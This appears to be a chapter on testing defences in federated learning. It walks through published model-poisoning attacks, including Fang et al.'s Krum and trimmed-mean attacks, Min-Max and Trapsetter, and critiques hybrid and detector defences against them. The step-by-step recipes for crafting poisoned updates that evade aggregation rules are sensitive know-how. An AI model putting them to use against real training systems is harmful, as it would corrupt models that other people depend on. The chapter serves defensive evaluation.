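An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Many published tests of defences don't include one, and many use easier data or fewer clients than a real system would have. A designer therefore has to repeat the tests under their own conditions and make a serious attempt to break the defence.

### The order of the tests

1. **Fix the failure model.** Use the earlier worksheet to settle the largest Byzantine fraction and the attackers' powers. Decide in advance how much lost accuracy counts as failure.
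2. **Train with no attackers and no defence.** Record the accuracy overall, for each class and for each client. Every later result is a comparison with this baseline.
3. **Add the defence, still with no attackers.** The difference is what the defence costs on an ordinary day. It can be large. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, but Krum reached only 46.9%.
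4. **Attack the plain average.** If the undefended model barely suffers, the attack is too weak or the task too easy for the test to show anything about the defence.
5. **Vary the clients' data and the Byzantine fraction.** Go past the planned fraction, to find out whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses.
6. **Run the standard attacks.** These include random noise, false labels, reversed gradients, small shifts and inner-product manipulation. Add backdoor tests if the failure model calls for them.
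7. **Attack the defence itself.** Assume the attacker knows the rule and its settings, and spend as much effort tuning the attack as went into tuning the defence.
8. **Repeat with several random seeds, and report the worst case as well as the average.** A deliberate attacker will pick whichever attack works best. The average is more relevant to accidents, which nobody picks.

### Fitting an attack to a known rule

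Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack. They record the answers in a vector s of +1s and −1s, then look for messages that push the server's result as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, the search has three steps:

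1. The attacker builds a false model w − λs, where w is the current global model and λ sets the size of the push.
2. They give their other clients almost identical models, so that the false model has close neighbours and a good Krum score.
3. They start with a large λ, run Krum themselves on the messages they expect the server to receive, and halve λ until Krum selects the false model.

The attack on the trimmed mean needs no search. If a parameter is about to rise, every Byzantine client sends a value just below the lowest honest one. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and one Byzantine client sends 0.7. The server drops one value from each end and averages the rest, which gives 0.95 instead of the honest mean of 1.0. The result is too low because the server discards the honest 1.2 along with the false 0.7.

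An attacker who can't see the honest updates can estimate them from what their own clients would have sent. The table gives error rates for neural networks trained by 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. CH-MNIST is a set of tissue images from cancer patients.

| Data and rule | No attack | Random noise | False labels | Fitted attack, own clients' data only | Fitted attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
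| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 30% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 25% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 20% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Anyone who tested Krum on MNIST with only noise and false labels would have concluded that attacks did not harm it. Fang and colleagues point out that the convergence theorems for these rules still hold, but such theorems leave out the constants that determine how bad the finished model is.

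They also proposed a defence in which the server computes the global model with and without each client's contribution, checks both versions on validation data, and drops the clients that do the most harm. It worked in some of their tests but not in others.

### A general recipe, and what it broke

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned the idea into a recipe for any rule. Every Byzantine client sends

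honest average + γp,

where p is a harmful direction and γ is the largest multiple that still gets past the rule. Fang and colleagues had stopped at the first value that worked, whereas this search keeps adjusting γ to find the limit.

The attack's effect depends heavily on the direction p. Against Krum on MNIST, pushing directly against the honest average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while using only the signs of that average lowered it by 24.1 points. An attacker can find the better direction by simulating the attack first. For a federation of 100 clients with 20 attackers, a simulation with 20 honest clients and four attackers was enough.

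The Min-Max attack is meant for attackers who don't know the aggregation rule. It makes γ as large as possible while keeping the false vector's distance from every honest vector no greater than the largest distance between any two honest vectors.

The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 20% of clients are Byzantine and can see all the honest updates. The last row is the validation-based defence, which uses a trimmed mean as its underlying rule.

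| Data and defence | Accuracy without attack | Attack of Fang and colleagues | Small shifts | Min-Max | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 36.8 |
| FEMNIST, MultiKrum | 86.6% | 34.5 | 15.7 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| MNIST, validation-based | 96.1% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 23.4 | 84.2 |

Keeping the rule secret gives little protection, since Min-Max does nearly as much harm as the fitted attack in two of these rows.

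An adaptive attack can be crude and still work if it exploits the way a particular defence makes decisions. In the attack that broke the validation-based defence, all the attackers send enormous vectors. When the server leaves one out to measure its effect, the underlying robust rule removes the others anyway, so the result hardly changes. Every client, honest or not, therefore gets almost the same score. The server can't tell which clients to drop, so it keeps some of the attackers, and a single enormous vector ruins the model.

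Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer. The server finds the direction in which the clients' messages vary most and removes the messages that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, this cut the worst loss from 36.8 points to 6.1, even though the attacks included one tailored to the defence.

Stronger attacks keep appearing. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, argue that earlier attacks were weaker than they could have been because malicious clients coordinated only within a round. Their own attack stays consistent across rounds. The Trapsetter attack, from *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), increased the impact by 5% to 15% over the best existing attacks. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack that requires no collusion. A test suite therefore goes out of date, so a designer should rerun it when a substantially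 different attack is published.

### What published tests leave out

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the experiments behind 50 defences and found six recurring errors. They retested three defences to see how much each error mattered. The trimmed-mean results below are for the attack of Fang and colleagues, with 20% of clients Byzantine.

| Error | How common | What the retests showed |
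|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% used only MNIST | The trimmed mean lost two points or less on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% | On clothing images, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as clients' data became more different |
| Slow training, with one gradient per round | About 40% | The attack cost 15 points on MNIST over 2,000 rounds, but two points over 50 rounds of federated averaging |
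| Few clients | Only 24% tested large populations | With about 300,000 clients, the attack had no effect on the plain average when under 2% were malicious |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | An adaptive attack got past a detector that had seemed perfect |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% gave no results per client | Under attack, most clients did worse than the overall figure |

Some errors in testing, such as training slowly or using a small population of clients, make attacks look more dangerous than they may be in practice, and so make an elaborate defence look more necessary. However, the attack in the test with 300,000 clients was designed to evade robust rules, so the result doesn't show that plain averaging would withstand a client that sends an enormous vector.

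FLDetector, the detector in the table, predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and excludes clients whose updates are far from the prediction. It caught every attacker and excluded no honest client on MNIST and on clothing images, but it caught no attackers on FEMNIST, where clients' data differ more.

Khan and colleagues then designed an attack on this detector. A malicious client computes the same prediction as the server and adds a harmful vector about as long as the usual prediction error. They tested the attack in 32 combinations of data, training method and number of attackers. At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of them, and all escaped in 20. The detector sometimes excluded honest clients instead. In one MNIST setting with 20% malicious clients, it missed every attacker and excluded 45% of the honest clients.

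The third defence, FedRecover, repairs a model after an attack by estimating what honest clients would have sent, which avoids most of the communication that retraining would need. In one comparison it recovered to about 76%, while simply retraining with honest clients for the same number of communication rounds reached about 80%. Any test of a defence should therefore include the simplest alternative given the same resources.

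Only three of the 50 defences went through these retests, so the review shows how common the errors are but not how many of the other 47 would fail.

### How many attackers to plan for

Most tests so far assume that 10% to 40% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, and then keep the malicious software working through every update. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker could reach a large share of phones, but would probably control the server too.

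One suggestion is to plan for at most 0.1% of clients having poisoned data and at most 0.01% being able to send arbitrary updates. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Some governments could afford that.

At these levels, robust rules and norm clipping both lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and norm clipping needs little more server computation than averaging. In most settings this held even with 1% malicious clients. Limiting how much data each client may contribute stopped most data poisoning, because the strongest version of that attack required each malicious client to train on thousands of mislabelled examples.

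They also conclude that the plain average is highly robust in this setting, but the evidence for that is weaker. For FEMNIST with 0.01% of clients sending arbitrary updates, they report a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another. More importantly, they measure accuracy at the best round of each run, which may have come before any attacker was selected. The server sampled 50 of 34,000 clients per round for 500 rounds, which gives about a 92% chance of selecting at least one attacker during training. As the researchers say, the attacker's update is so large that the model learns nothing more after receiving it.

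Such a result is reassuring only if the server tests the model after every round and can restore an earlier version. Norm clipping removes the problem with almost no downside, so the study is a good argument for using simple bounds rather than no defence.

In a federation of ten hospitals or banks, a single Byzantine client makes up 10% of the total, a thousand times the 0.01% suggested for phones, and there is no sampling to dilute its influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a takeover is unlikely because such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software. They also report that poisoned data had no effect on the plain average in their tests.

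Contracts deter deliberate attacks, but they don't prevent a faulty data export. The tests also used poisoned records from a small share of all patients or customers, sometimes concentrated in a few of 50 organisations. Peng and colleagues found that the plain average could score 11 points below a better defence when one of only ten clients had false labels.

The fraction of bad clients to test therefore depends on the system. For phones, a designer can test 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, using the real sampling procedure. For ten hospitals, the test should cover one, two and three bad ones. A software fault that affects half the clients at once falls outside both ranges and needs its own test. The study also leaves out backdoors, which a single client can plant in an undefended model.

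### Many defences under the same attacks

Blades is an open-source test suite that tests defences under identical conditions. The user lists the rules, attacks and settings in one file, and the software trains a model for every combination. A simulated malicious client can alter its data, gradients or final message, and colluding attackers can read the honest updates before sending their own.

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, used it for about 1,500 training runs, with six rules, six attacks and three datasets. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median were vulnerable to several attacks. Newer rules that combine several techniques generally did better, but each result depended on how the clients trained:

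- **One gradient per round.** Small shifts and Min-Max did the most damage. Reversed gradients had little effect on clothing images, even with 30% malicious clients.
- **Twenty local steps per round.** Small shifts and Min-Max did much less. Reversed gradients defeated four of the six rules on clothing images with only 15% malicious clients.

Divide-and-conquer was one of the defences that failed. Its designers had tested it with one gradient per round, but with local steps it failed on clothing images when just 5% of clients reversed their gradients. This result also limits Khan and colleagues' finding that federated averaging is harder to poison, which was based on a different attack. Designers should test a defence with the exact training procedure they intend to use.

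Another rule, SignGuard, compares the proportions of positive and negative values in clients' updates. It stopped the small-shift and Min-Max attacks in their original form, but both could get through after the researchers altered them to keep those proportions normal. The rule that performed best under local steps clips updates and then groups them. The main comparison did not test it against an attack designed for it, and it may lose its lead under such an attack.

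The suite also shows how other parts of the system interact with a defence. Under the small-shift attack, client momentum consistently helped every rule, while server momentum hardly helped, in line with the theory that averaging must happen before the server combines messages. Random noise added to protect privacy weakened the rules. At a strong privacy setting with 10% malicious clients, every rule did little better than guessing. Tests of a system that will use such noise therefore need to include it.

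Every client took part in every round of these runs, so the results don't show how the rules behave when the server samples a few clients from a large population. Centred clipping and bucketing did well in their designers' own tests but did worse than the other rules here, although the researchers give no detailed results for either method.

ByzFL is a similar open-source library that provides robust rules and configurable attacks, and can simulate differences between clients' data. With either tool, a designer doesn't have to reimplement known attacks, but still has to write any attack aimed at a new defence.

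### Signs of failure during training

A test should run for as long as real training will, because an attack can lower accuracy slowly. When Shejwalkar and colleagues ran one test for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, norm clipping lost almost five points of accuracy, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. The operator of a real system might never notice such a loss, because nobody knows what accuracy the model would have reached without the attack. The tester should therefore also plot accuracy in every round next to that of a run without attackers.

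A model can stop recognising rare classes while its overall accuracy still looks tolerable. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from every CIFAR-10 class except one, then attacked the trimmed mean.

| Training data | Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall accuracy | 71% | 43% |
| Unbalanced | Overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
| Unbalanced | Average of the ten classes' accuracies | 52% | 27% |
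| Unbalanced | Accuracy on the common class | 86% | 64% |

The attack reduced the average accuracy of the model trained on unbalanced data from about 48% to 23% on the nine rarer classes. Much of this loss does not show in overall accuracy, which includes the common class, so the model seems to withstand the attack better by that measure.

A sudden jump in the training loss suggests that honest clients' gradients have grown out of control. Li and colleagues found this in the Blades tests, where four aggregation rules failed on clothing images after random noise from 10% of clients disturbed the model. Limiting the length of gradients during training and normalising the values inside the network reduced the problem, with no change to the aggregation rule.

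Results that change with the random seed are also a warning sign. The seed affects the starting model, how the data is divided and which clients the server samples, so a defence that works with one seed may fail with another. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged three runs for each result, but Min-Max still did 3.9 points more damage to MultiKrum on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew less about the honest clients, a difference they attributed to chance. A lead of three or four points based on three runs is therefore no reason to choose one defence over another.

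## Combining defences against threats not known in advance

Tests of a defence cover only the attacks the tester thought of. A deployed server may not know which attack it faces or how many clients are malicious, and the attackers may change tactics during training. Researchers have tried running several defences in every round and combining their results, switching between defences as training proceeds, and using a detector trained on many attacks.

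### Choosing among several rules, or merging them

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes one method for each of two situations. Hybrid-R is for a server that holds a small reference set of correctly labelled examples. A round has three steps:

1. The server applies every rule in its collection to the clients' updates.
2. It takes a trial step with each rule's result and measures the loss on the reference set.
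3. It keeps the trial model with the lowest loss.

This resembles Zeno's test, except that the server scores rules instead of clients. Hybrid-NR needs no reference set. The server treats the rules' results as updates from a new, smaller group of clients and combines them with one final rule. The default final rule is FreqFed, which groups updates by the direction of their low-frequency parts and averages the largest group.

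The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and five rules return 1.0, 0.9, −1, −1 and −1. Hybrid-NR, which merges the results, follows the largest group and returns −1. Hybrid-R, which chooses one result using reference examples, returns 1.0 if those examples are representative. Hybrid-NR therefore works only if most of the rules withstand the attack, while Hybrid-R needs just one that does.

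In the tests, 30 clients with different data trained for 100 rounds on clothing images, CIFAR-10 or phone-sensor recordings of people's movements. Up to half the clients were malicious. The six attacks were inner-product manipulation, Min-Max, reversed gradients, two backdoors, and an attack designed to exploit momentum. No existing rule did well against all six, and centred clipping failed completely against the momentum attack on all three datasets. On average across the attacks, both hybrids lost well under 10 points of accuracy on the two image datasets, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious.

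The researchers also tested combinations of attacks. FreqFed withstood inner-product manipulation and a backdoor called Neurotoxin separately, but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. Both hybrids withstood this mixture, as well as attackers who alternated between attacks from round to round.

Three of the rules that the hybrids use, Krum, the trimmed mean and divide-and-conquer, require the number of attackers, so a server without that knowledge still has to guess. The results are also limited because the researchers define harm as a change in test accuracy, which a well-hidden backdoor barely affects. The hybrids add a modest amount of computation. On CIFAR-10 they took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for Krum, and the server could run the rules in parallel.

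### Why a combination can be weaker than its parts

A hybrid is appealing because it might stop every attack that any of its rules can stop. This requires at least one rule to withstand the attack and the server to identify which one. In Hybrid-R, a backdoor can make the server choose the wrong model, because the model with the lowest loss on ordinary examples may be the one with the backdoor. A hybrid can also fail against small shifts, which may distort every rule's result at once.

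The Trapsetter attack, which the same researchers designed to find the hybrids' weaknesses, works like this:

1. The attacker uses their own data to predict the next global model.
2. They test nearby models along two directions, one opposite to the expected update and one random, and pick the least accurate.
3. They send updates that would bring a plain average to that model. Each malicious client uses a different scale and search distance, so that the updates don't look alike.

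None of the hybrids' rules is designed to detect this kind of search. Trapsetter's extra 5 to 15 points of damage, mentioned earlier, occurred in tests against Hybrid-R with at least 30% malicious clients. A larger reference set reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

If every rule in a combination has a proven robustness coefficient κ, then any result the server picks, or any average of the results, has a squared error of at most the largest κ times the honest spread. With 10% Byzantine clients, a hybrid of the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum has only Krum's guarantee of 6.6, almost eight times worse than the trimmed mean's 0.84. The hybrid may do better in practice, but an attacker who fools the selection can push it towards its weakest rule. Adding the plain average removes the guarantee.

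The server could instead keep only the clients that every defence accepts. The researchers left this approach out because defences often disagree when clients' data differ, so the server may have no clients left. If five defences each wrongly reject 20% of honest clients, and their mistakes are independent, only about a third of honest clients pass all five.

The combinations of Fenaux and colleagues avoid the problem of selection, because the server always applies both the first defence and fine-tuning.

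### Switching rules as training proceeds

Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, have the server learn which rule to use. Their method is a contextual bandit, a program that learns by trial and error which action works best in which conditions. Each round has four steps:

1. The server measures how much the updates vary in length, how closely their directions agree, and how long their average is.
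2. It uses these measurements to predict the reward from the plain average, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. It adds a bonus for rules it has seldom tried in similar conditions, and picks the rule with the highest total.
3. It applies that rule and measures the model's accuracy on a small validation set.
4. It calculates the reward, which is the change in accuracy minus λ times the rule's cost, and updates its predictions.

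The costs are 0.1 for the average, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The attackers either enlarged their updates or disguised them by matching the average length of the honest clients' updates. The table gives final accuracy.

| Clients' data and attack | Average | Median | Krum | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different, enlarged updates | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
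| Moderately different, disguised updates | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Similar, enlarged updates | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

Switching was never far behind the best fixed rule, which is useful when the best rule isn't known in advance. It came first only once, by just over one point.

The paper's conclusions go further than its results. Haque and colleagues describe Krum as the best fixed rule when clients' data are similar, but it had the lowest accuracy. They also argue that the plain average's success against disguised updates was deceptive because the attack had compromised the model, and that switching was more cautious. But under this attack the switching server used the plain average in 94% of rounds, and no test showed what hidden damage the plain average had allowed.

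The paper describes λ as controlling risk, with higher values making the server more cautious. But a higher λ should favour the average, since it increases the penalty on the robust rules, which need more computation. In the experiment, the server used the average in 92% of rounds at the lowest λ and 94% at the three higher ones.

Learning by trial and error is also dangerous. The server has to try the plain average to learn when it works, and one enormous update in such a round can ruin the model before the server measures the result. A safer version would leave out the plain average or restore the previous model after a sudden drop in accuracy. The attackers kept to one attack throughout each run, so the experiments don't test whether the server can adapt when the threat changes. Haque and colleagues also didn't test attackers who manipulate several of the server's measurements at once,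 and they leave this to future work.

### A detector for many attacks and a malicious majority

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, address several simultaneous attacks by a large majority of clients. They rely on the fact that a model is usually more confident about examples it has trained on. Every client has to train on a few examples chosen by the server, and the server checks how confident the client's model is about them. Before federated training begins, the server prepares a detector:

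1. It collects a small set of clean examples and copies each one many times, which strengthens their effect on training.
2. It trains 100 models on these examples, some honestly and some with known attacks, and picks one of the honest models as a reference.
3. For each of the others, it measures how far the predictions differ from the reference model's, both across all classes and for the correct class alone.
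4. It trains a classifier to separate honest models from malicious ones using those two measurements.

During training, each client adds the server's examples to its own data. The server takes the same two measurements of every client's model and averages only the models that the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects them all, the server keeps the model whose predictions are closest to the reference model's.

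In the main tests, 27 of 30 clients were malicious, and seven attacks took place in every round: false labels, backdoor triggers, reversed updates, random parameters, flipped bits, added noise and shrunken parameters. The table shows accuracy when clients' data differed greatly.

| Data | FedGuard | Median | FLTrust | Plain average, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 64.0% | 27.4% | 97.3% |
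| Clothing images | 84.3% | 56.1% | 46.6% | 85.9% |
| Traffic signs | 87.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.2% |

The lead over FLTrust is partly due to the experimental set-up. The server's clean set was 0.01% of the data, and FLTrust was given a set of the same size. For MNIST that is about seven images, too few to include one of each digit, whereas FLTrust's default is 100 examples.

The attacks were also weaker than their names suggest. The one named after *A Little Is Enough* added random noise instead of a carefully chosen shift, and the attack on Krum halved the parameters without the search that Fang and colleagues use. The median still scored 64% on MNIST with nine-tenths of the clients malicious, which suggests that some of the attacks cancelled each other out.

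In a smaller MNIST test, the reported accuracy on all ten digits was 84.8%, although seven of the eight clients were malicious and the server never accepted an update from those seven. This result is hard to reconcile with the set-up. The model must have learned from the one honest client, whose data included copies of the server's few images. But the researchers' method of dividing the data usually gives almost all the images of a digit to one client, so the honest client's share should have contained only one or two digits.

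Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the backdoor triggers worked, or test the detector on an attack it had not been trained to recognise. Every client receives the server's examples, so a malicious client that knows the defence can learn them properly while training on poisoned data for everything else. It can also train its own honest model on those examples to estimate what the server expects.

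### Hiding updates from a server that has to inspect them

Combining defences gets harder when the system must also protect privacy. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Krum, FedGuard and both hybrids need to inspect. The workaround described earlier for the geometric median doesn't cover fully Byzantine clients.

Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, developed a protocol that lets the server compare updates without seeing them. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately. To share the number 5, for example, a client picks a random number, say 3, and gives the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1 and x = 2 to two other clients. They receive 8 and 11. Together they can work out the 5, but neither can do so alone. (The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at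 a fixed limit, so that a single share gives no hint of the number's size.) The protocol has five main steps:

1. Each client splits its gradient into shares and sends one to every other client.
2. The clients use their shares to compute shares of the distance between every pair of gradients. The server reconstructs the distances and corrects errors caused by false shares.
3. The server finds each gradient's n − b nearest neighbours and retrieves their sum, hidden by a random mask. The clients don't learn which neighbours it chose.
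4. The server sends shares of the masked sums back to the clients. They remove the mask and compute shares of the distances between the sums.
5. The server uses these distances to apply Krum or MultiKrum, and reconstructs only the final result.

This amounts to nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a robust rule. If b of the n clients are Byzantine and up to z may collude to spy on the others, the protocol requires n > 3b and n > 2(z + b). With 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, it can protect privacy against up to nine colluding clients. The privacy guarantee assumes that the server doesn't collude with any client, and the server still learns all the distances.

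Each client must send a lot of data, because the amount grows with dn², where d is the number of parameters. In an earlier protocol for MultiKrum without mixing, it grows only with dn. Egger and Bitar reduce d with zero-order gradient estimates. Each client measures the loss slightly ahead of and behind the current model in a random direction that all clients share, and reports the slope as a single number. With 64 directions and 7,840 parameters, the messages are about 123 times smaller.

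In tests on MNIST with 40 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, mixing raised MultiKrum's accuracy under inner-product manipulation from 45.5% to 60.0% with ordinary gradients, and from 48.4% to 54.9% with zero-order estimates. Against the small shifts and false labels, both versions with mixing reached 87% to 90%. The protocol allows mixing without exposing updates, but it does not correct the weaknesses of the robust rule that remain after mixing.

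The reduction in communication is much larger for language models. When Egger and Bitar fine-tuned a model with 355 million parameters, each client reported only five numbers per round, about 71 million times fewer than a full gradient. Over 20,000 rounds of training, each client reported 100,000 numbers, still far fewer than one full gradient contains. These figures leave out the extra communication needed for secret sharing. The test had 15 clients, three of them Byzantine, and included only the small-shift attack.

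### When privacy noise gives attackers cover

Even with secure aggregation, the average or the finished model can reveal something about the data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that including or removing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. If clients add the noise themselves, their updates vary more, which makes malicious ones harder to recognise.

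Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, the honest clients' gradients are identical, and each client adds privacy noise with variance V. Averaging the 90 honest updates reduces the variance to about 0.011V. But even the lowest possible κ at this Byzantine fraction, 0.125, allows attackers to cause a squared error of about 0.125V, which is about 11 times the error the noise would cause without attackers.

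Better algorithms can reduce this loss of accuracy, but *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that they can't remove it. Every algorithm that is both differentially private and robust to Byzantine clients has a minimum error, part of which comes from the tension between the two goals. The proof turns any such algorithm into a private algorithm for data held in one place, with corresponding privacy and accuracy, and then applies a known limit on the accuracy of private algorithms.

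Client momentum can still recover some accuracy, because it averages out independent privacy noise as well as gradient noise. Computing it only from gradients that already contain the privacy noise doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Egger and Bitar's protocol isn't an exception to the minimum error, because it protects the messages but adds no noise to the result.

Jiang and colleagues point out that privacy noise, much like poisoning, lowers a model's confidence about its training examples. FedGuard treats low confidence as a sign of attack, so it may reject honest clients that add noise to protect their users' privacy.

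### What surveys conclude about general protection

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* matches five families of defences with nine kinds of threat and concludes that no single mechanism covers every threat. It recommends combining mechanisms, such as Bulyan with a method for asynchronous training, in which the server doesn't wait for slow clients.

The survey's table also shows how a checklist can mislead a designer into using too few defences. Between them, robust aggregation and asynchronous training have a tick for all nine threats. But the table lists robust aggregation as a defence against evasion, which happens after training has finished, and against backdoors, which defeated several robust rules in the tests described earlier.

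The two methods can also interfere with each other. In asynchronous training, honest clients may compute their updates from different versions of the model, which makes the updates harder to compare. The survey describes Sageflow, which groups updates by age before applying a robust rule.

The later survey by Raj P V and colleagues sorts defences by what they protect or where they act: the training data, clients' updates, the aggregation step, the global model or the server. Cryptography is a further category. This grouping is more useful for planning because it shows which parts of the system have no protection. The survey also lists what each category needs. Defences that inspect updates often assume a limit on the number of attackers, and may require validation data or trusted hardware. Encryption protects updates but is slow, especially for neural networks.

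Raj P V and colleagues recommend "carefully selected hybrids" over any single mechanism, but warn that layered defences are more complex and that their thresholds are hard to coordinate. For example, a clipping limit that suits ordinary gradients may be too low once clients add privacy noise, because the noise makes honest updates larger.

### General-purpose defence or stated limits

Hybrid defences are meant to provide a general-purpose defence that does well on average and avoids disastrous results. This is useful in practice because the server doesn't know in advance which attack it will face, and relying on a single rule gives attackers a fixed target. A defence that loses a few points of accuracy under every attack may be a better choice than one that is almost perfect against five attacks and useless against a sixth.

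The alternative is to make a narrower claim and prove it. A Byzantine guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it assumes nothing about what the bad clients send. It does assume limits on how many there are and how much honest clients' data may differ, and it covers only a defined kind of harm. An operator can compare these conditions with the system and see where they might not hold. Success against six or seven known attacks doesn't establish any such conditions, and Trapsetter shows how quickly a new attack can lower the results.

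A hybrid defence can select among rules to improve ordinary performance and still keep a worst-case guarantee, provided that every rule has a proven bound and is set for the largest number of attackers the system is meant to withstand. Even if the defence selects the wrong rule, the damage stays within the weakest rule's bound. This bound does not cover backdoors or malicious majorities, which need separate defences with their own stated assumptions.
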